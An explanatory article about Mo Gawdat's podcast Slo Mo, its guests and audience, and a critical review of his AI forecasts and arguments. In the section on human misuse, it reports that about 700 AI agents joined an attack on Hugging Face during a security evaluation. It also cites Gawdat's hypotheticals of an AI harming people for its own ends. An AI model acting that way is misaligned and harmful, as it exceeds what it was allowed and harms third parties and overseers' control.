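# Slo Mo: Mo Gawdat's podcast and his views on AI

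## The host, the show and its audience

*Slo Mo: A Podcast with Mo Gawdat* is an interview programme that ran from 2020 to 2024. Its host is an Egyptian writer and former technology executive who spent eleven years at Google, the last five at Google X, the company's laboratory for long-shot projects. Apple Podcasts lists 319 episodes and describes them as conversations between Gawdat and "some of his wisest friends" about purpose, happiness and fulfilment. The description does not mention AI. Gawdat has since become a frequent speaker on the dangers of AI. AI was seldom the main subject of *Slo Mo*, though people often say the show moved from happiness to AI.

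Gawdat repeatedly uses three terms when he talks about AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, though writers set the threshold differently. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. These aims can conflict, since makers and users sometimes intend harm.

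### A career in business

Gawdat trained as a civil engineer at Ain Shams University in Cairo and later took an MBA in the Netherlands. He started at IBM Egypt as a systems engineer, went into sales, moved to the computer company NCR in Abu Dhabi, and then spent seven and a half years at Microsoft. According to the episode notes for The Diary Of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* (2023), he joined Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets, went to Google X in 2013, became its chief business officer, and left in 2018 to work on happiness. Gawdat says on his website that he "helped launch close to half of Google's global operations".

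Google X's projects included self-driving cars, Project Loon, which aimed to supply internet access from balloons, and Makani, which tried to generate electricity with tethered kites. Gawdat ran the commercial side. He was not an AI researcher, and none of the jobs he lists was in research. He can speak from senior experience about how a large technology company chooses what to build and sell, but his job titles give him no special authority on how AI systems work inside or whether anyone will be able to control a superintelligence. His claims on those subjects should be judged on his arguments. He also left Google more than four years before ChatGPT brought large language models to a mass public.

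The people who book Gawdat have not been careful about the distinction. Steven Bartlett, the British entrepreneur who hosts The Diary of a CEO, billed him as a "happiness expert" in 2021 and as an "ex-Google officer" in 2023. The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026) presents him as a whistleblower, although its notes describe forecasts and opinions about AI and mention no disclosure of secrets.

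### The happiness equation and One Billion Happy

The show grew out of a bereavement. Gawdat's son Ali died in 2014, at twenty-one, after an operation to remove his appendix. Gawdat blames a preventable medical error. Seventeen days later he began to write about happiness, and the writing became *Solve for Happy* (2017), whose central idea is the happiness equation:

happiness ≥ your perception of the events of your life − your expectations of how life should behave

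If a train journey takes forty minutes, a passenger who expected twenty-five gets off annoyed, while one who expected an hour gets off pleased. On Gawdat's account, their moods differ because their expectations did, and the annoyed passenger can either expect less of trains or see the extra fifteen minutes differently, perhaps as time to read.

Jen Fisher, Deloitte's chief well-being officer, introduced the idea to listeners of the firm's *Solving your happiness with Mo Gawdat* as "a simple equation". Perceptions and expectations have no common unit, so the subtraction is a figure of speech, and the formula works as a reminder to look at the two things a person can change without changing the world. This is decent advice for something like a late train, but less clearly good for someone whose expectation was reasonable and whose treatment was unjust, because a person who learns to expect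 less may also stop pressing for better.

Gawdat launched the One Billion Happy campaign in 2017 to spread this thinking, aiming to make a billion people happier. Slo Mo was part of the campaign, and the notes to many episodes end with the line "Only with your help can we reach One Billion Happy". His website now asks supporters to put happiness first, practise the skills, and tell two people who will each tell two more. If nobody broke the chain and nobody heard the message twice, twenty-nine rounds would reach a little over a billion people. But hearing about happiness doesn't necessarily make people happier, and the campaign has no obvious way to count how many people it has made happier. The Diary Of CEO's *The Happiness Expert That Made 51 Million People Happier* (2021) gives a running total in its title, but the figure is best read as publicity.

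It is a little unclear how much of an organisation stood behind the campaign. Gawdat writes on his website that it is "not an organized movement", but in 2022 he introduced his friend Sonja Dippel to Slo Mo's audience as the head of a One Billion Happy foundation, which she ran from the Netherlands.

### How the show worked

In a typical episode, Gawdat talked with one guest for about an hour, without advertisements. Podcasting Today's *Slo Mo podcast reaches hundreds of thousands of downloads*, an undated notice from the show's early period, promised "extraordinary conversations with everyday people", but the guests it named hardly fit that description: the philosopher Alain de Botton, the Starbucks co-founder Zev Siegl, the broadcaster Jason Silva and the happiness lecturer Tal Ben-Shahar. Many later guests were therapists, doctors, entrepreneurs and authors with a new book, and Gawdat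 regularly introduced them as friends.

In the dated episode descriptions in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Slo Mo*, a typical 2022 title joined a name to a lesson, such as "How to Quit Your Job and Dance Around the World", and the notes listed about a dozen points from the conversation. The last point was often the guest's definition of happiness or "top tip" for it. Rose Hood, who runs a London café, named a loving and loyal support network. The Dutch singer Karin Bloemen advised listeners to cherish what is and "stay out of the waiting room". John Butler, a meditation teacher in his eighties whom Gawdat interviewed in Bakewell's parish church, thought the word "happy" was too small, and Gawdat called that conversation perhaps the most genuinely Slo Mo episode he had made. Some subjects were much darker. Bloemen spoke about sexual abuse in her childhood, and Astrid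 Holleeder, whose testimony helped to put her gangster brother in prison, spoke for nearly two hours about living in hiding.

For part of its early run, the show came out twice a week. Slo Mo's notes for an interview with the writer Emma Gannon, from 2020 or 2021, list new episodes "every Sunday and Thursday". By April 2022 the notes listed only Sundays. The episode numbers are consistent with this change. Episode 200 appeared on 2 July 2022, at most two and a half years after the show began, and the other 119 episodes are spread over the remaining 119 weeks. That average of one a week includes repeats, such as the June 2024 "rewind" of an interview with the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis.

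At the end of April 2022, Gawdat told listeners that they could now watch the show on YouTube in high definition. On 14 May he published what he called one of the show's first face-to-face interviews, with John Vincent, co-founder of the fast-food chain Leon. He had filmed it with a portable studio in a rented London flat. He later recorded a run of episodes at Hood's café in South Kensington and another run on a month-long tour of the Netherlands, where his guests included Prince Constantijn and Princess Laurentien of the Dutch royal family. One topic on the tour was why Slo Mo had not been very slow recently.

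Gawdat also used the show to accompany his books. *That Little Voice in Your Head*, about how the brain tends to make people miserable, came out on 26 May 2022. In June and early July he ran a series of interviews under its title, whose guests included two psychotherapists and a specialist in changing habits. He ran another series in 2024 for *Unstressable*, which he wrote with Alice Law. Apple Podcasts' June 2024 listing for *Slo Mo* includes an episode from that series with Corey Keyes. The show covered *Scary Smart*, his 2021 book on AI, mainly in a single interview with the technologist Christopher Nguyen in April 2022.

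### The end of the run

The last series, "It's Not What They Told You", changed subject again in autumn 2024. Gawdat talked to the financial writer John Rubino about the dollar and to the economist Grace Blakeley about corporate power. The series closed on 12 October with Slo Mo's *Is the U.S. Leading Us to Nuclear War?* (2024), an interview with the economist Jeffrey Sachs about American foreign policy and the risk of nuclear war. Its chapter list on Mo Gawdat's *Slo Mo Video Episodes* begins with "Goodbye... For Now".

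The podcast's pause has lasted more than two years. In March 2026 the Sachs interview was still the newest *Slo Mo* episode on Anghami, a Middle Eastern streaming service. In November 2026 Gawdat's website referred to the podcast's "run" in the past tense and named no successor. He also writes free essays on the newsletter platform Substack, with a monthly live chat for paying subscribers. In February 2026 he launched Emma, an AI dating and relationship-coaching app. Another book, *Alive*, was due in October 2026 but is now due in 2027. The AI documentary *Chasing Utopia* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a continuation of the interviews. He says he spent two years travelling for it to meet people such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

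### How many people listened

Good audience figures for Slo Mo are scarce, and the most reliable are also the oldest. Podcasting Today reported "hundreds of thousands of downloads to date" and listeners in 89 countries. Downloads count files rather than people, so one loyal listener to a twice-weekly show could account for a hundred in a year. The country count shows how widely the audience is spread but not how many people listen in each country, since one listener is enough to add a country.

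For the podcast's full run, Gawdat gives a rank rather than a total, calling it "a #1 mental health podcast globally". This is a promotional claim with no chart, country or date attached. Podcast charts vary by platform, country and category and change daily, so a show can truthfully say it has been number one somewhere without having a large audience. Apple (2023) published British top tens for the year's top shows, most followed shows and most shared shows, and Slo Mo is in none of them, even though it was regularly recorded in London. Many successful podcasts miss a national top ten, so this rules out little more than a mass British audience on Apple's platform in 2023. Listener ratings are even less informative. On Audible's British site, the Sachs episode had only one rating, which was one star from someone who objected to its politics.

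Gawdat has reached large audiences mostly through other people's programmes, even before Slo Mo existed. He told his listeners in 2022 that two television appearances had launched *Solve for Happy*, one on Channel 4 in Britain, which went viral, and one on the Dutch talk show RTL Late Night. The Diary of a CEO later brought him a larger audience. He counts six appearances on it, all of which are in the programme's listings.

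Gawdat's first interview on Steven Bartlett's *The Diary Of A CEO* came out on 11 October 2021 and dealt with Ali's death and the happiness equation. According to the notes for *How to Pursue Yourself Ruthlessly and Make the Journey Back to Human*, the May 2022 Slo Mo episode in which Gawdat interviewed Bartlett, it was in September and "reached millions". Gawdat returned to Bartlett's show that same May with *That Little Voice in Your Head*. The third interview, on 1 June 2023, was the "emergency episode" about AI. The fourth, about stress, accompanied *Unstressable* and was in the show's Apple Podcasts listing by April 2024. Gawdat discussed AI again on 4 August 2025, in *Ex-Google Exec (Mo Gawdat) on AI*, and on 1 June 2026. The turn from happiness to AI that people attribute to Slo Mo therefore took place on Bartlett's show.

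*The Diary of a CEO* has a far larger audience than *Slo Mo*. Bartlett (2024), in *Apple confirms The Diary of a CEO is The UK's #1 Podcast*, claimed 50 million downloads and views a month and roughly 3 million per episode. If that is right, one ordinary episode of his programme drew several times the total that *Slo Mo* had reported for its whole early period. The comparison is rough because the figures are some years apart, Bartlett's adds video views to audio downloads, and both come from parties with a commercial interest. The per-episode average also doesn't show how Gawdat's own episodes performed. These problems are unlikely to explain so large a gap, and it has probably widened since. The World Economic Forum's *Steven Bartlett* profile, current in 2026, gives more than 60 million listens and views a month and over 13 million YouTube subscribers.

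Bartlett opened the June 2023 interview by calling it "probably the most important podcast episode I have ever recorded", according to The Singju Post's transcript, *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* Gawdat's website carries a quotation from Forbes in which Bartlett says Apple had named it 2023's most shared podcast episode "in this part of the world". If he meant Britain, the claim is wrong. Apple's most shared episode there was another from Bartlett's programme, with Tim Spector on diet, and Gawdat's interview was not in the top ten. The claim may be true elsewhere, since Apple made separate charts for nearly a hundred countries and regions and Bartlett does not name one in the quotation. Bartlett also now has a business tie to Gawdat, who is Chief AI Officer at Flight Story, the media company Bartlett founded.

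Gawdat has been a guest on many programmes, of which Bartlett's is the largest. Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Mo Gawdat* had indexed 674 episodes across 355 podcasts by March 2026. That total includes episodes that only discuss him, so the number of interviews must be lower.

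## AI on Slo Mo: the episodes and the guests

Only five of *Slo Mo*'s 319 episodes were mainly about AI, and three of those came out within eight days in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Late in its run, the show turned towards politics and economics rather than AI.

### Counting the episodes

Global Player, a British radio and podcast app, lists every episode from 19 April 2020 to 12 October 2024, with a title and at least the opening of a description for each. It lists repeats and each half of a two-part interview as separate episodes.

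| Year | Episodes | AI as main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 76 | 0 |
| 2021 | 97 | 3 |
| 2022 | 53 | 1 |
| 2023 | 52 | 0 |
| 2024 | 41 | 1 |

The total is six if you include the first half of an interview with the technology writer Azeem Azhar, which covered fast-growing technologies in general. Either way, the share is below 2%.

Episodes with AI as a side topic are harder to count, because most of the descriptions break off after a few lines. MyPodcastData has much fuller notes for 50 episodes, 43 from December 2021 to September 2022 and seven from May to August 2024. One of the 50 is about AI, and two more list it as one topic among several. At that rate, the whole run would contain about thirteen episodes that list AI among several topics. This is a rough guess, since most of the 50 date from the year after Gawdat published a book on AI. Gawdat billed a July 2024 interview with Kevin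 Kelly, the co-founder of *Wired*, as a conversation about optimism and living fully, for instance, though it could easily have touched on AI.

Gawdat and his guests often discussed technology, usually as a source of distraction, and they talked about phones much more than AI. Nir Eyal explained how to become "indistractable", Pamela Paul listed things people have lost to the internet, and the paediatrician Michael Rich discussed children and screens.

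*Slo Mo* had no episode about AI in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Two days after Gawdat's "emergency" interview with Bartlett, the show published a conversation with Tori Jenae about growth after trauma, and a week later one with Deepak Chopra about self-awareness. From 9 September to 9 December it ran fourteen consecutive episodes on love and relationships, five of them repeats. Gawdat probably chose to keep the podcast for its original purpose and discuss AI elsewhere, where he could reach larger audiences.

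### September 2021

The show ran a cluster of AI episodes only once, around the launch of *Scary Smart*. Azhar was the first guest, in a double episode on 4 September, three days before his own book, *Exponential*, came out. He and Gawdat began with exponential growth, in which each gain is larger than the last, and the idea that companies follow what the public shows it wants, which Gawdat described in his notes as "where our power lies".

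The second half covered AI. Gawdat's list of topics for it included the danger that AI will learn from the worst of humanity as well as the best, the need for more accountability in the technology industry, and the more cautious point that even an exponential process would take a long time to match the human brain. How long depends on the starting gap, since a quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. In 2021 there was no agreed way to measure the gap between machines and a brain.

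A week later Gawdat spoke for 68 minutes, in two parts, with no interviewer to question him. He warned that the first part might scare people because the stakes "may be existential", and promised that the second would be more hopeful. He also expected listeners to wonder what AI had to do with One Billion Happy and assured them it would make sense soon, which suggests they weren't used to hearing about AI. This was the fullest statement of his views on AI that the show carried.

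*Slo Mo* then went back to its usual subjects. The guest on 18 September was Lisa Miller, a psychologist who studies spirituality. Four days later Gawdat discussed AI on someone else's podcast. In DLA Piper's *Part 1* (2021), he told a partner at the law firm that people have a responsibility to "educate and parent AI". The book came out on 30 September, and on that week's *Slo Mo* he talked to the Australian podcaster Sarah Grynberg about the art of interviewing.

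### Christopher Nguyen on machines that learn

The interview with Christopher Nguyen on 16 April 2022 was probably the show's most technical interview about AI. Nguyen fled Vietnam in 1978, worked on early flash memory at Intel and became the first engineering director of Google Apps. He was now running Aitomatic, a company that works on AI for industrial settings where a mistake can kill people. Gawdat explained that he was doing the interview then because *That Little Voice in Your Head* was due out in six weeks. He expected the media to stop asking about *Scary Smart*, and he wanted to give its message more depth before they did.

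One question in the notes on MyPodcastData is how a developer can write code that creates an independently intelligent entity. In short, the developer writes a procedure for learning, and the program then adjusts itself as it works through examples. Nguyen and Gawdat discussed the press coverage of the "Cat Paper", a famous demonstration from 2012. Google researchers fed a large neural network millions of unlabelled still images from YouTube, and part of the network came to respond strongly to cats' faces, although nobody had programmed a definition of a cat.

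They also discussed the idea that much of life is predictable and that algorithms can therefore replicate it, and asked whether machines could have creativity, emotions or consciousness. It is reasonable to think that predictable behaviour can be replicated. For example, a program that has learned the regularities in a composer's work can produce new music in the same style. But accurate prediction can't settle whether the program feels anything while doing so.

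The episode's title included the claim that intentions come second to impact. This is a practical rule for someone who puts AI into factories. Good intentions don't help a person the machine has injured, so the engineer has to ask beforehand what the system could do. The rule is also a useful answer to anyone who thinks well-meaning people will automatically build safe AI, but it is hard to follow when nobody can foresee the impact, as often happens with a general-purpose technology.

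The two men also discussed whether guns kill people or people do, and the answer in the notes is "both". That answer works for AI as a tool, since the maker and the user can share the blame. It is less helpful for the kind of superintelligence described in *Scary Smart*, which, unlike a gun, could have aims of its own.

A listener who reviewed the show on Apple Podcasts the next day said the interview had left them "much more optimistic" about AI. This is only one review, but it suggests the episode was not especially frightening.

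### Rumman Chowdhury on errors and intelligence

After 114 more episodes of *Slo Mo*, Gawdat returned to AI as a main subject on 28 June 2024. His guest was Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and founded Parity, which audits algorithms. Such auditors examine systems already in use, for instance by testing whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another.

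According to the chapter times on the show's page, about thirteen minutes of the episode were on technology companies, including why Chowdhury no longer worked in the industry, how Google's culture had changed, and why legal conduct is not always ethical. The next twenty-four minutes covered whether AI reflects society, the errors it makes, and whether people should believe what it tells them. Forty minutes in, the discussion turned to what intelligence is and whether AI is more intelligent than people, which took eight minutes. The last four minutes were on whether AI will give people more free time.

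The middle part deals with a series of connected problems. A system trained on what people have written and done picks up their prejudices along with their knowledge. It can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and a user who mistakes fluency for authority will pass the error on. These problems can arise with quite modest AI, whereas *Scary Smart* depends on the claim that AI will inevitably become smarter than people.

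Chowdhury's profession and Gawdat's book therefore address different risks. An auditor can catch a system that is wrong more often about women than about men, because the auditor can find out the right answers. A superintelligence would be much harder to check because it would know more than the person checking it. But people who focus only on superintelligence may neglect faults that are already doing damage and could be fixed now.

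### AI as a side topic

Jimmy McLoughlin, a former adviser to the British prime minister on business and technology, appeared on the podcast in January 2022 to talk about the future of jobs. "Will AI replace most jobs?" was one of eleven topics, alongside the growing role of influencers and life as a stay-at-home father. In May 2024, Gawdat and the neuroscientist TJ Power spent about six minutes of an 80-minute conversation on a different question, whether AI "taking traditional jobs" could leave more room for creativity, wording that implies at least some of the jobs will go.

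Gawdat discussed AI in more depth with the Egyptian satirist Bassem Youssef in April 2024. The longest chapter of *Unstressable with Bassem Youssef* (Gawdat and Youssef, 2024), at nearly twelve minutes, was about how AI will affect people. It followed chapters on whether the world was heading into more conflict and on "the end of the truth". Gawdat called the talk "somewhat pessimistic" and said it offered no easy answers.

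Several other guests had a connection to AI but mainly discussed other subjects on *Slo Mo*. Gawdat once dialled into Caggie Dunlop's podcast expecting to be asked about *Scary Smart*, but when she came on his show in January 2023, they discussed astrology and Saturn. He and the meditation teacher Sah D'Simone had gone "back and forth between AI and spirituality" in an earlier conversation, but he titled their *Slo Mo* episode "Discovering The Secret To Sassy Spirituality". In July 2023, he introduced Nikki Mirghafori as a Buddhist teacher with an interest in the ethics of AI, but billed the episode as about silence and emotional healing.

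A listener could learn from the AI episodes that modern AI learns from examples, that it inherits human faults, and that the companies building it need watching. They would learn very little about AI safety research, and the closest the show came to it was Chowdhury's auditing. Gawdat billed none of his guests as an alignment researcher. The topic lists for Nguyen and Chowdhury do not include interpretability (trying to work out what a neural network is computing inside) or tests of whether a model will deceive its supervisors.

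### The guests and the turn to politics

The guest list was broad from the start. The first guest was Thupten Jinpa, a former monk who became the Dalai Lama's English translator. Several practising monks followed, including Matthieu Ricard and Ajahn Brahm. Gawdat also interviewed the psychologists Daniel Goleman and Kristin Neff, the composers Ludovico Einaudi and Max Richter, and dozens of entrepreneurs. He thought his conversation with Edith Eger, who survived Auschwitz, was possibly the most powerful he had aired. The physicist Kostya Novoselov, a Nobel laureate, came on with the artist Kate Daudy to talk about chaos. Lisa Barnett described a library that records every life a soul has lived.

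The early episodes rarely covered politics. In December 2021 Mark Gober, who had earlier been on the show to talk about consciousness, argued that government is inherently oppressive and that a free market may be enough to keep order. Five weeks later Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, discussed his novel about a world with no banks, stock market or billionaires. Gawdat told listeners that the extra politics "isn't a coincidence". He said he avoided the subject as much as he could, but felt a duty to do something about unfairness.

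Over the next two years, Gawdat covered politics and economics only in occasional episodes, on subjects such as refugees and the climate. He returned to them in 2024, with the libertarian Tom Palmer in February, Youssef in April and a repeat of the Varoufakis episode in June, when several countries were preparing to vote. The series "It's Not What They Told You" followed, with five episodes between 16 September and 12 October, as many as he had made about AI in four and a half years.

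The series began with Brett Christophers, a political economist, on why rents keep rising and who gains when housing markets crash. The second guest, Andy Coulson, a former editor of the *News of the World* and communications director for David Cameron, discussed bias in the news. His introduction in the show's notes mentions his conviction in the phone-hacking scandal. Rubino, Blakeley and Sachs completed the series. These five differed in their politics, as did Gober and Varoufakis. They mainly shared the suspicion in the series title, that powerful institutions had misled the public. Gawdat interviewed them one at a time, so they did not have to answer each other.

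### How Gawdat handled contested claims

Gawdat interviewed as an admirer. His notes for the neuroscientist Jill Bolte Taylor begin with "Fanboy alert", and he often described guests as heroes or teachers. A listener's October 2024 review on Apple Podcasts compared the show to an Italian dinner in a cosy bistro in Venice. This warmth suits guests like Eger, who are describing their own lives and don't need cross-examination, but it is a serious weakness when a guest makes a factual claim that most experts reject.

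The clearest case is Stephen Meyer, whom Gawdat interviewed in December 2021 under the title "How to Disprove the Theory of Evolution and the Scientific Case for God". Meyer works at the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of having been designed. One of his arguments compares evolution to a thief guessing the combination of a bike lock. The thief will eventually open a lock with a few dials, but he will run out of time if it has too many. Meyer argues that so few of the possible proteins work that random mutation could not have produced them in the time available.

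The comparison leaves out natural selection. A bike lock gives no sign when one dial is right, whereas selection keeps any small change that helps an organism reproduce, and later changes build on it. Evolution also generally modifies genes that already work, so it does not have to start from a random string. Another argument in the notes on MyPodcastData is that DNA is like software, so someone must have programmed it. DNA does resemble software, but the dispute is over whether a process without a programmer can produce such a code.

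Gawdat sided with Meyer in this interview. He reminded listeners that he had argued for a designed universe in *Solve for Happy*, and asked them to "give us a chance". The notes do include the question of what Darwin got right. But Gawdat had an obvious challenge available from his own show, where about nine months earlier he had praised the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman for a theory of perception that relies heavily on natural selection. He did not follow Meyer with an evolutionary biologist. On Christmas Eve 2022 he repeated the interview under the new title "Proving the Existence of God", and told listeners that Meyer had made "a compelling case".

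## Gawdat's warnings: job losses, concentrated power and a difficult transition

In interviews about AI, Gawdat has faced harder questions than he asked guests like Meyer. He believes that companies and governments will keep building AI because they fear one another, and that people will use it to do great harm long before any AI does so on its own. The argument is serious, but his predictions of when these things will happen have often been wrong.

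### The three inevitables and the race

*Scary Smart* (Gawdat, 2021) makes three claims that Gawdat calls inevitables: AI will happen, it will become smarter than people, and bad things will happen. He explained the first in June 2023, telling The Diary Of A CEO that nothing would stop AI because of "humanity's inability to trust the other guy". His example was the response of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to an open letter calling for a pause. In Gawdat's paraphrase, Pichai said he couldn't stop because his company would go to hell if he did and others didn't.

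Gawdat called this a prisoner's dilemma in *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, a Digital Disruption interview from about 2025. In the table below, companies A and B each choose whether to hold back or build. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

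If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and only 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. So A should build either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. They end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Regulation can change these payoffs. Suppose a law takes 2 points from any company that builds. Building now gives A 2 points instead of 4 if B holds back, and 0 instead of 2 if B builds, so A does better by holding back in both cases. But if the law applies only to A, then A holds back, B builds, and A gets the worst result in the table. Bartlett raised this problem in 2023 when Gawdat proposed taxing AI businesses at 98% (he said "70, 80" later in the same interview). Bartlett said he would move to Dubai. "You're right," Gawdat answered. "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?"

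An agreement could also work if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Rivals who deal with each other for years can promise to hold back for as long as the other does, so if one breaks its promise, the other stops holding back too. Gawdat doubts that anyone could check, since a company might carry on secretly in its laboratory and a fourteen-year-old might write code in a garage. Secret laboratories are a real problem, but teenagers are a much smaller one, because the largest models need more computing power than any teenager can afford.

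Gawdat's favourite example also shows the value of checking. He argues that American scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and that Germany had already given up. German physicists continued reactor research until 1945, but he is right that Germany had no serious bomb programme after 1942. The Americans didn't know that, but they would have learned it from reliable inspection.

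The race is therefore less inevitable than Gawdat suggests. The table also assumes that building alone is the best result for the builder. If both companies thought building alone would probably end in disaster for the builder too, its payoff would fall from 4 to below 3, and each would want to hold back as long as the other did. Gawdat went further in *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), an episode of The Diary of a CEO, where he said the law obliges Pichai to keep advancing AI. He overstated the obligation, since American company law gives directors wide discretion over how to serve shareholders.

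### What people would do with AI

Gawdat told Bartlett in 2023 that he wasn't afraid of the machines. He could imagine an AI removing oxygen from the air because it rusts circuits, or clearing people out of New York to make room for data centres. But he put the chance of such events at "zero percent", at least for the next 50 to 100 years, because he expected people to cause a catastrophe with AI first.

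That reasoning doesn't justify an estimate of zero. A catastrophe caused by humans would rule out a later one caused by machines only if it stopped AI development, and wars often speed up weapons research. Machines have also already done small-scale harm that nobody ordered. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

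His account of human misuse is more convincing when he describes ordinary incentives. An AI assistant that books all of someone's travel, for example, could choose British Airways over Emirates because somebody earns more from that ticket, and a traveller who had stopped checking would never notice. He is less convincing on war. In 2025 he told Bartlett that many wars are a way to use up ageing weapons so that the arms industry can replace them and lenders can finance the replacements. As support, he cited world military spending of $2.71 trillion in 2024. That figure is about right, but it includes salaries and pensions, and neither the total nor the fact that someone profits from a particular war shows what caused it.

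Gawdat expects AI to concentrate power, with most of the gains going to whoever owns the "digital soil", his term for the models and the computing power behind them. He argues that the more work a tool does, the more its owner gains. The best hunter in a tribe had only a spear and could feed people for a few extra days, while the best farmer had the soil to grow his crops and ended up with an estate. Industrialists and technologists later became millionaires and billionaires as their tools did more of the work, and he says that with AI the tool does nearly all of it.

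Cheap technology also gives weak groups new power. Gawdat's example is the Houthis in Yemen, who can use a $3,000 drone to threaten a warship worth hundreds of millions. He expects powerful states and companies to respond with more surveillance and control, which would reduce everyone's freedom.

He then asks what happens to people whose work nobody needs. A government might pay them a universal basic income, a regular sum for everybody, funded by taxes on the companies that own the machines. Gawdat fears that the owners would come to see these people as a cost and push the payments down. This is a reasonable worry, since people living on an allowance can't strike as workers can. But they could still vote, and companies need customers with money to spend. Gawdat also mentioned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that anyone could download. If good models stay cheap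 and open, the companies that build them will find it harder to keep all the gains.

### The argument about jobs

When Bartlett suggested in 2025 that AI would create new jobs, Gawdat called the idea "100% crap". Bartlett argued that when steam power became cheaper, people found so many more uses for it that the coal industry grew, and that cheaper software might likewise lead people to want far more of it. Gawdat replied that earlier machines had replaced muscle, which left people free to work with their minds, but AI replaces the mind. He expected manual jobs to last longer, because robots would need another four to five years to become good enough and manufacturers would then need time to build enough of them.

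Gawdat challenged Bartlett to name one job that neither an AI nor a robot could do. Bartlett named his girlfriend's breathwork retreats, and Gawdat asked who her customers were. They were probably accountants or people like them, who could no longer afford a retreat if they lost their jobs. This is a good point, because job losses in one industry can spread to another that AI can't enter. The challenge itself proves less, because people have usually been bad at naming future occupations, and new ones appeared anyway.

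Gawdat also uses his own company as evidence. He told Bartlett that Emma, his relationship app, would once have needed 350 developers, and that he was building it with two engineers and several AIs. By September 2026 he was saying it would have taken about 400 engineers and four years. Both figures are his guesses about what the app would have required without AI. Even if either is accurate, Emma didn't put 350 people out of work, because the start-up could never have afforded to hire them.

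### The years of hardship

In 2023 Gawdat still thought people could change course. By August 2025 he believed that a "short-term dystopia" was unavoidable and would last "exactly" 12 to 15 years. He said its signs had appeared in 2024 and would grow in 2026, followed by "a clear slip" in 2027. Counting from 2027, the hardship would end between 2039 and 2042. His acronym for what will change, FACE RIPS, covers freedom, accountability, human connection and equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power.

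Gawdat expects the hardship to end with what he calls the second dilemma, in which competition eventually leads people to hand over all the important decisions to AI. A general whose enemy lets an AI direct its missiles has to do the same, because no human can respond in time, and companies face similar pressure. He expects the handover to save humanity, since he thinks a superior intelligence would behave better than the people it replaced.

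How long the hardship lasts depends on when that handover happens, and Gawdat's estimates are inconsistent. On Digital Disruption he said it was 12 to 15 years away, then a few minutes later said "5 to 7 years, maybe 12 years at most". He also said that people could shorten the dystopia to "a blip", which leaves a range so wide that his forecast is hard to prove wrong.

### A billion times smarter

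Gawdat predicts that AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans by 2049, according to his publisher's page for *Scary Smart*. On the Walker Webcast in 2022, he also gave 2049 as his forecast and attributed the date 2045 to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but in 2023 he told Bartlett that the book said 2045.

Doubling something 30 times multiplies it by about 1.07 billion. If AI was already level with people in 2021, its intelligence would have to double about every 11 months to fit 30 doublings into the 28 years to 2049. Gawdat told Walker that machines would overtake people in 2029. Starting from that date, AI's intelligence would have to double every eight months for 20 years.

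It isn't clear what would be doubling. One plank can be twice as long as another because length has a unit and a zero, but intelligence has no agreed unit of this kind. IQ tests rank people against each other, with the average set at 100 and most people within 15 points of it, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Computing power does have units, but a thousand times more of it doesn't make answers a thousand times better.

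Gawdat tried to illustrate the number for Walker by comparing people to a fly and AI to Einstein, but even that comparison doesn't give a factor of a billion. A person has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly, which has about 140,000. Neuron count is also a poor measure of intelligence.

He made a similar mistake with IQ in 2023. He gave ChatGPT an IQ of 155, said GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, and concluded that another tenfold increase would mean an IQ of 1,600. By the same method, GPT-3.5 would have had an IQ of about 16, which is too low for a model that impressed people. The second inevitable doesn't depend on these numbers, since AI can become better than people at one task after another without anyone knowing how many times smarter it is.

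### The forecasts and their record

Gawdat made his most recent dated forecasts at a technology conference in Barcelona. According to *Mo Gawdat* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), he told the audience in September that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. He also expected an "agentic explosion" within a year, with teams of up to a thousand AI agents working on single problems for days or weeks. The table lists these forecasts alongside his earlier ones.

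| Source | Forecast | Due | Record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gawdat, 2021 | AI a billion times smarter than people | 2049 | Too vague: no unit |
| Walker Webcast, 2022 | A machine that out-thinks people at everything | 2029 | Not yet due |
| The Diary Of A CEO, June 2023 | AI redefines the world | 2025 or 2026 | Too vague |
| Same interview | Furlough for workers affected by AI | Mid-2024 | Wrong |
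| Same interview | GPT-5, perhaps with an IQ of 1,600, possibly within months | About the end of 2023 | Wrong on timing; the IQ has no clear meaning |
| The Diary of a CEO, August 2025 | AGI | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong by his definition |
| Same interview | A clear slip into dystopia | 2027 | Too vague |
| Same interview | AI investment creates a trillionaire | Before 2030 | Clear enough to score by the deadline |
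| Same interview | Robots can do manual work | 2029 or 2030 | Not yet due |
| Βλαχάκης, September 2026 | An "agentic explosion" | September 2027 | Too vague |
| Same speech | The world is unrecognisable | End of 2027 | Too vague |

Gawdat's furlough forecast is the one that most clearly failed. He expected governments to set up something like the pandemic schemes, which paid the wages of people who couldn't work, but none had done so for AI by mid-2024. He was more careful about GPT-5, saying only that it "could be" a few months away. OpenAI released it in August 2025, more than two years later.

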